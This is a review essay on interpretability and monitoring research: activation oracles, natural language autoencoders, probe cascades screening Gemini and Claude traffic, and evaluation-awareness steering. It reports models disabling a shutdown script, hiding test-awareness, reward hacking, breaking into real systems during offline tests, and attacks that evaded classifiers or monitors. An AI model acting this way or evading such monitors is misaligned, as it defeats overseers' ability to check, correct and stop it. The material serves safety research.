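The activation oracles used in AuditBench are trained copies of the model being studied. A researcher runs the original model on some text and records an activation, which is a list of numbers, often from halfway through the model's layers. She inserts the activation into an early layer of the oracle and adds a question in English, and the oracle writes an answer. The insertion works because both models use lists of the same length.

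*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, each trained on about a million examples. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts the standard training data into three kinds: questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and passages of web text in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. Training takes little compute, about 90 GPU-hours for the Llama model. The researchers trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then used it unchanged on fine-tuned versions. This suits auditing because an auditor doesn't know in advance which flaw to train for.

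The answers are hard to trust, however. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as anyone reading the conversation could. It would then score well on a test without revealing anything about the model's processing. The oracle can also guess from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, questioned about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up a rationale about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, which probably made both problems worse.

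Careful questioning removes some of the error. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", and subtracting the score the oracle gives "deployment" from the score it gives "evaluation". The researchers ask twice, once with each option last, and average the two differences. Suppose the correct difference is 0.4, but the oracle adds 1 to the score of whichever option comes last. The measured difference is −0.6 when "deployment" comes last and 1.4 when "evaluation" does, so the average is 0.4. Averaging cancels the effect of option order, but it can't detect whether the oracle is guessing from reconstructed text.

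*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends using better conversational data, including text the model itself wrote, and feeding in activations from several layers and positions at once. According to the paper, these changes will probably solve the problems only partially.

### Predicting through a list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a step that a person can inspect. An encoder compresses the model's activations into a sparse list of concepts, and a separate decoder sees only that list. To train the pair, the researchers split passages of web text into a beginning, a middle and an end. The decoder has to predict the end from the concepts, so the text needs no labels. Its predictions improved steadily during training, but some concepts tended to fall out of use, and the researchers had to add a loss term to keep them active. Without that term, the concepts stopped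 becoming more interpretable or became less so.

The researchers can then fine-tune the decoder to answer questions. Suppose it answers that a model is about to refuse a recipe because the dish contains nuts, and the list of concepts is "recipe", "allergy" and "refusal". A reader can see that "nuts" isn't on the list, so the decoder must have guessed. An ordinary oracle provides no such list. But the list restricts only the decoder's evidence, and the decoder can still draw a wrong conclusion from the right concepts.

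This kind of assistant is the main example in Jacob Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Steinhardt calls it ambitious because, with enough data, predicting a model's behaviour should require a complete understanding of the model. But that understanding would be in the assistant's weights, which nobody can read either. As a more practical option, Steinhardt suggests rewarding an assistant for making claims that people can test, or for how well people do on a task after reading its answers. Either reward would depend directly on how good the explanations are, unlike the way Anthropic trains NLAs.

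### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of that activation, up to about 500 tokens long. The NLA's reconstructor is a copy of the model's earlier layers, and it estimates the original activation from the description alone.

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation this way, so the researchers started with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. At this stage the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

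Reinforcement learning does the rest. The verbalizer writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, and each earns a reward:

r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h, and the researchers scale h to length 1. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the reward is −0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the reward is −0.8. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely, while the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from its starting point. By the end of training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

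Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and ran five tests in which the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a text classification test, the Opus NLA improved from 83% to 86%. This NLA had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of the five tests, so reconstruction may be a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. A language model that simply read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information but don't show that an NLA is needed to get it.

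The two parts could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, early runs that skipped the supervised stage produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers expect that enough training pressure would produce it again.

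### An audit with and without NLAs

The researchers then tested NLAs on a version of the model from the best-known auditing game. The model has a hidden objective of pleasing reward models. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it with different sets of tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited documented errors in reward models.

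Agents with an NLA could win without access to the training data. Anthropic had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any set-up. They had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

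But when agents could search only the first-stage training data, which included the invented research paper describing the biases, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. Agents that could search all the data did worse, and tended to look in the later-stage data first. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The set-up favoured NLAs in three ways. The researchers made the NLA from the flawed model itself, so it started with some information about the flaw, as it would in a real audit. They also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rule had undervalued. Most importantly, they read a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text that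 named specific habits but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The flaw also came from training on synthetic documents, a kind of training that made internal tools more effective in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs didn't improve an agent's predictions of behaviour that nobody had planted.

### Checking the findings on Claude Opus 4.6

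The pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 is better evidence because nobody had planted the behaviour and the researchers used other methods to check what the NLAs suggested.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the right language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training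 data.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph also showed a precomputed answer outweighing the tool's result. The descriptions mentioned deception too, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

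Evaluation awareness was harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation. The researchers instead changed things that ought to affect the belief. For each conversation they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and counted the conversation as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of them. On this measure:

- awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4%, or 2 of 50, and both of those users were designing tests.
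- steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction.
- rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 sets that the researchers tried.

This is fairly strong evidence that NLAs detect something related to evaluation awareness, but the percentages mean little on their own. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, a rule that needs only one flagged description out of 50 would still flag about 5% of conversations. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the NLA measure detected evaluation awareness less often than the model openly mentioned being tested, so it can also miss obvious cases.

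The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the vector worked better than a random one. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into meaningful changes in activations. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because a researcher could edit an invented description in the same way. The model's behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through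 Anthropic's public interface.

### Useful text with invented details

An NLA's reward depends on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description, not on whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation. A number plate similarly identifies a car without describing its engine. They see the same problem in a model's chain of thought, which people also tend to treat as a report on the process that accompanies it.

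Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). However, linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the invented content in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. One judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text the open-weight model had read. A second judge saw only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates.

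| Model under study | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of the description they take up | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

A description full of errors can still be useful because the errors are seldom random. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and two of them resemble the surname. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Opus 4.6. When the text was about Korean historical records, the description from its NLA included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

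The judge compared claims only with the source text, so it would count a correct claim about what the model was planning to write as unsupported. The error rates in the table therefore don't measure how often statements about the model's internal state are false. That rate matters most for safety, and nobody knows it. An auditor can't check a claim that the model suspected a trick by reading the text, as they could a claim that the text mentions a chronicle.

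More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Useful detail also increased. To measure this, they had a judge answer a question about a text using either its own description or the description of a deceptively similar text, such as one where Bob lent Alice a book instead of the reverse. At the start of reinforcement learning, the judge was typically 2 to 3 times as likely to answer correctly with the right description as with the wrong one. After a few hundred steps, it was 3 to 11 times as likely.

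The wording also depends heavily on the supervised stage. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, but some gave more plausible descriptions than others. If two different descriptions of an activation earn the same reward, training does not favor the true one.

Lek and colleagues propose a change to the reward, called Flow-NLA, because the original can fail to reward informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly narrows it to right or left. The average of right and left is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than it would be without the description, and the description earns no reward. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If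 the noisy copy is halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the description to determine that the activation pointed right.

On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. But it still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that such wording can be unsupported.

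### Single words instead of sentences

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens as a way to find the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment. The lens does not produce sentences, which removes most of the opportunity for fabrication.

It improves on the logit lens, which works badly if later layers would have rearranged the numbers before the model's last matrix reads them. The Jacobian lens corrects for the rearrangement. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the notation of *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, the lens is roughly:

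J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_middle

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The average covers many prompts and the effects on the current and later positions. W is the model's last matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the first number in the final list scores "cat", the second scores "dog", and the later layers swap the two numbers. For a middle activation of (3, 1), the logit lens would output "cat". The Jacobian lens multiplies by J to get (1, 3) and correctly outputs "dog".

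Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue that language models keep a small set of concepts available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. Anthropic invited outside commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and one contributor, Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also commissioned, describes the evidence for this kind of working memory as compelling. It predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour. A more sceptical commenter on the review concluded that the lens doesn't hallucinate but hasn't yet been shown to work better than counting words.

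An average over many positions can also be noisy. If the true effect of one number on another is 1, and three positions give 1 but a fourth gives 9, the average is 3. In October 2026 Anthropic reported preliminary results for an improved version, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the groups, mostly by discarding the bad ones. In the example, dropping the fourth position restores the correct value of 1. In Anthropic's tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

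Because the lens is a fixed linear map, it can fabricate much less than a language model can. However, it can't show how concepts relate. If it returns the words "grader" and "mislead", the model might be planning to mislead a grader, or it might have noticed someone else doing so. The lens also picks out what a model is ready to put into words, which may leave out some dangerous information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same worry about NLAs, giving the example of a model that can't describe the trigger for its own backdoor.

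### Deciding what to believe

Anthropic's researchers rely on the themes of NLA descriptions and distrust the details. In their tests on Opus 4.6, claims about the general subject of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. They also give more weight to claims that recur, because claims that appeared in the descriptions at several of a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, since neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

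A researcher can also delete a claim and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims made it worse, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to settle individual cases. All these rules come from claims about the text, which the researchers could check. They have to assume that the same rules hold for claims about a model's suspicions or plans.

The remaining option is corroboration by another method, as with the search of the training data and the attribution graph. This works but is slow, and NLAs already take a lot of compute to run. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider doing this for much longer conversations impractical. Training also takes more compute than it does for oracles. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma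 took 16 GPUs a day and a half.

In December 2026, Lindsey and his team judged that such tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the error rates support that judgement. Anthropic nevertheless already bases some of its production monitors on them. A monitor has to act on the description it gets, without the days an investigator can spend confirming what a description suggests about one conversation.

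## Do internal signals work as monitors of models in use?

Internal signals already work well enough to screen users' requests for dangerous help, and Google and Anthropic have both built systems based on them. These systems rely on probes because natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on all of a model's traffic. There is much less evidence that internal signals can catch a model deceiving its developers.

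### How a probe monitor works

A model computes activations at every token it reads or writes. A probe multiplies these activations by its learned weights to score each token, and the monitor combines the token scores into one score for the whole text. In an arrangement called a cascade, the text passes if this score is clearly low, and the system blocks the request or raises an alert if it is clearly high. Anything in between goes to a larger model, which reads the text and decides.

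How well a monitor works depends heavily on how it combines the scores. Suppose that it flags a prompt when the combined score is above zero, and that a ten-token request for an attack scores 8 on every token while harmless text scores −1. In a 20-token prompt the average is 3.5, so the monitor flags it. If the same request appears in a 1,000-token prompt, the average is −0.91 and the monitor misses it. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but the longer a text is, the more likely it is that some harmless token scores high by chance. A compromise is to average every stretch of ten tokens and take the highest average. The request in the long prompt then still scores 8, while a stray token scoring 8 among harmless ones raises its stretch only to −0.1, which is too low to be flagged.

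Probes need little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer. It does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate monitoring model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, say that using a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the model.

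Probes have two drawbacks. Only someone who runs the model can see its activations, so a company that rents access to a closed model can't add its own probe. A developer also has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a text classifier works on any model's output.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because a request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the person who has to fix it. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on different kinds of data. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens of code, and the researchers inserted an attack request into the harmful ones. For another test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro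 rewrite each attack as a natural part of a story.

The table gives error rates for three probes and for two Gemini models simply instructed to classify the prompt. The "rolling" probe takes the highest weighted average over stretches of ten tokens, using learned weights.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
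|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack, although it had caught most of the short ones. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better, because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up. One probe that used a plain maximum instead caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

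Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers' overall performance using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The rolling probe scored 2.64%, slightly worse than Flash at 2.04%, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Despite its low overall error, the probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation.

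In a cascade, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either classifier alone. Another version did better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance, and both designs the researchers chose from it ended up using an operation similar to a maximum.

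Google has since used these findings to add probes that detect cyberattack requests to versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes make it possible to catch ordinary misuse with less compute, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Weapons questions to Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version checked a model's input and output separately. Attackers got around it by splitting a question across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that read the question and answer together was harder to evade but took 50% more compute. The new system puts a probe in front of such a classifier.

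The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error the weight

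w = exp(z/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z is the probe's score at that token, averaged with those of the 15 tokens before it, τ controls how uneven the weights are, and the sum runs over all the tokens. When τ is 1, a token with a score of −4 gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one with a score of 3. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless without a penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

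The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. With the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with Haiku's. That could mean the activations contain information that can't be found in the text. A simpler explanation is that the probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model that may represent the meaning of the text more accurately than Haiku does.

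In the final system, the probe watches everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
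| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The new system used about an eighth as much compute as the cascade without a probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

The other two improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its earlier classifiers. But in their own comparison, the earlier design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

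A serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the first. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, they would have found about two. This suggests that adding the probe didn't make the system much easier to attack, but it doesn't show that the probe made it harder. Nobody found a universal attack, meaning a single method that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail an unprotected model gives. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found universal attacks on the cascade without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

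*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that both companies now use cascades that start with a probe. These cascades are among the clearest successes of pragmatic interpretability, and building them did not require explaining how either model recognises an attack.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer checks 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, with a monitor that detects 95% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

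true alerts = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alerts = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9% of the alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The rolling probe for Gemini flagged 0.7% of harmless short prompts. At that rate, it would raise about 7,000 false alerts per million such prompts, too many to use it alone to block requests.

A second stage solves much of this problem. If a larger model reviews the 1,095 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the others, about 90 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. The developer pays to run the larger model on only about 0.1% of the transcripts. But this calculation assumes that the larger model doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. The second stage also can't recover the five harmful transcripts that the probe missed, so the first stage should usually err on the side of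 flagging too much.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare the worst events can be. After learning that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests meant to have no internet access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage didn't use activations. It scanned the text for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have raised about 481,000 false alerts on the same transcripts to find those four incidents.

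An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because the collection process had left out the set containing it, so a more accurate classifier would not have found it.

A monitor is also hard to evaluate when the cases it is meant to catch are rare. Developers can check the alerts it raises, but they can't count the cases it misses without reading the rest of the traffic, so they rely partly on known or invented cases. OpenAI tests its internal monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also uses red-teaming and audits of current traffic. If simulated attacks are easier to spot than real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high.

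### Less reasoning on the page

The main alternative to an internal monitor for detecting misaligned behaviour is a second model that reads the first model's chain of thought. This works only as long as the first model writes its reasons for acting there. Suppose it does so in 90% of the cases where it misbehaves, and the monitor recognises 95% of the reasons it sees. The monitor then catches about 86% of the cases. If the model writes down its reasons in only half the cases, the same monitor catches about 48%.

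Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey cites both results as reasons to improve and deploy white-box monitors more urgently.

Anthropic's result is about what a model can do, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it misbehaves. OpenAI's result bears more directly on oversight because it is about how much a monitor can learn from what the model does write. Neither result shows that internal monitors will be able to detect what the chain of thought leaves out, since a shorter or less informative chain of thought increases the need for these monitors without making them more accurate.

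Anthropic wants white-box monitors to catch misbehaviour during training as well as in use. It already runs some monitors that build on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet a primary line of defence.

OpenAI has gone further in making probes part of routine monitoring for misalignment. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post, the probes at the start of its internal system inspect every token the model produces and escalate worrying signals. The design resembles the cascades for misuse, but it looks for misbehaviour by the company's own model. The post welcomes this work but warns that finding something interpretable in a model doesn't show that using it improves safety more than simpler methods based on behaviour. To find out how much the probes add, OpenAI would need to count the incidents that they caught and a reader of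 the same transcripts missed.

### From misuse to deception

Success at detecting misuse doesn't show that probes can detect deception, partly because misuse is much easier to label. An expert can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with an attack. But whether a model is deceiving someone also depends on what it represents as true and what it is trying to do. If a model falsely reports that a program passed its tests, it may be lying, it may have misread the output, or it may be following an instruction to play a part, and the text can be identical in all three cases.

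Researchers can create examples of lying by telling a model to lie or by training a model organism to do so. The idea is plausible, since Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes detected deceptive intent. But a probe trained on requested lies may learn to detect the request. It could then score very well in tests and still miss lies that nobody requested. The linear probe for Gemini missed 99% of attacks because the prompts were longer than those in its training data. Moving from staged lies to real ones could harm detection just as much, and developers have far fewer known cases with which to discover the failure.

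Reward hacking, where a model cheats to score well on a task, may be a useful step between the two. Developers can often check whether a model solved a programming problem or only tampered with the tests, so they can label examples without guessing at its intentions. In September 2026, Goodfire reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect it in real time. Detecting reward hacking goes beyond detecting misuse, since the model itself is misbehaving, but it doesn't cover a model that behaves well on every task developers can check while pursuing another aim.

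The threat can also come from the model's own training. An attacker writing a prompt can't see the probe's score and controls the activations only indirectly, whereas training shapes them directly. Training against any monitor can make it less reliable. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that neither the Google nor the Anthropic paper deals with models learning to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

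### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on monitoring in its argument that the company's models are safe. It claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had, the report judges it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Part of the internal monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it reviews models' actions after the fact. Such a review can stop a model from repeating a harmful action, but it can't undo an irreversible one. To prevent irreversible harm, the company relies on measures that block actions, including sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and classifiers.

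The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

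The judgement applies to Anthropic's monitoring as a whole, so it doesn't show that probes in particular failed. But if the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do catastrophic harm, the monitoring has to improve before they can. Outsiders also can't check how serious the withheld examples were, which is a reason to be cautious about any developer's published account of its own monitors.

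Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change during the company's review. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, which could let the next reviewers test the monitors themselves.

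## Can interpretability explain and correct misbehaviour in real models?

Tools for examining a model's internals have helped explain some misbehaviour and correct some, but seldom both in the same case. When Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated real incidents in 2026, their most convincing explanations came from editing transcripts and watching what the model did next.

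### Repairing a test

The best-known case is still the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, which raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers the effects both in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article on the model's system card, describes internal representations that activated when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. Suppressing them made the model mention being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic also found that the model's internal recognition of tests became more prominent during training, so some of the apparent improvement in its behaviour may have come from getting better at spotting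 tests.

The 8% is informative only if subtracting the vector removed the model's suspicion without also weakening its tendency to refuse. Subtracting random vectors can't test this, because a random direction hardly overlaps with any particular concept. Researchers could instead remove the refusal component from the vector. If the vector is (3, 1) and the second number represents refusal, they would subtract (3, 0) and check whether the effect remains. They could also subtract the original vector while giving the model harmful requests that don't look like tests. If this only removes suspicion, the model should refuse those requests as often as before.

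Even with the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer. The steering showed that 0% was too optimistic, but it didn't reveal a secretly malicious model.

Google DeepMind points out that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat the simple steering vector. The researchers needed to know little more than which prompts looked like tests. A simpler method is to write more realistic tests, but Google DeepMind thinks this will be very hard to do well enough in the long run, which is a good reason to work on steering.

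Another option is to stop relying on the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for three families of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In all three, the model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it usually suspected this even when it didn't say so. Steering had evidently not become a routine way to fix tests that models recognise.

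The same problem affects claims to have corrected a model. The September 2025 issue of the digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* covers a study of deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written rules before they act. The training substantially reduced scheming, but part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

### A cause in the instructions

*AI Safety at the Frontier* also summarises a study in which several frontier models resisted shutdown to finish a task, with some disabling the shutdown script 89% of the time. As described earlier, Google DeepMind found that such behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro came from confusion about priorities, although it looked like self-preservation. A clearer prompt removed the confusion.

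The effect of the new prompt is better evidence than the chain of thought that suggested it, because the reasons a model writes down may be false. If the resistance had come mainly from a drive to keep running, at least some of it should have remained after a clearer instruction. Google DeepMind treats searching for such a minimal prompt change as a good test of understanding in its own right. The method was about as simple as possible, since the researchers needed only a hypothesis about how the model interpreted its instructions.

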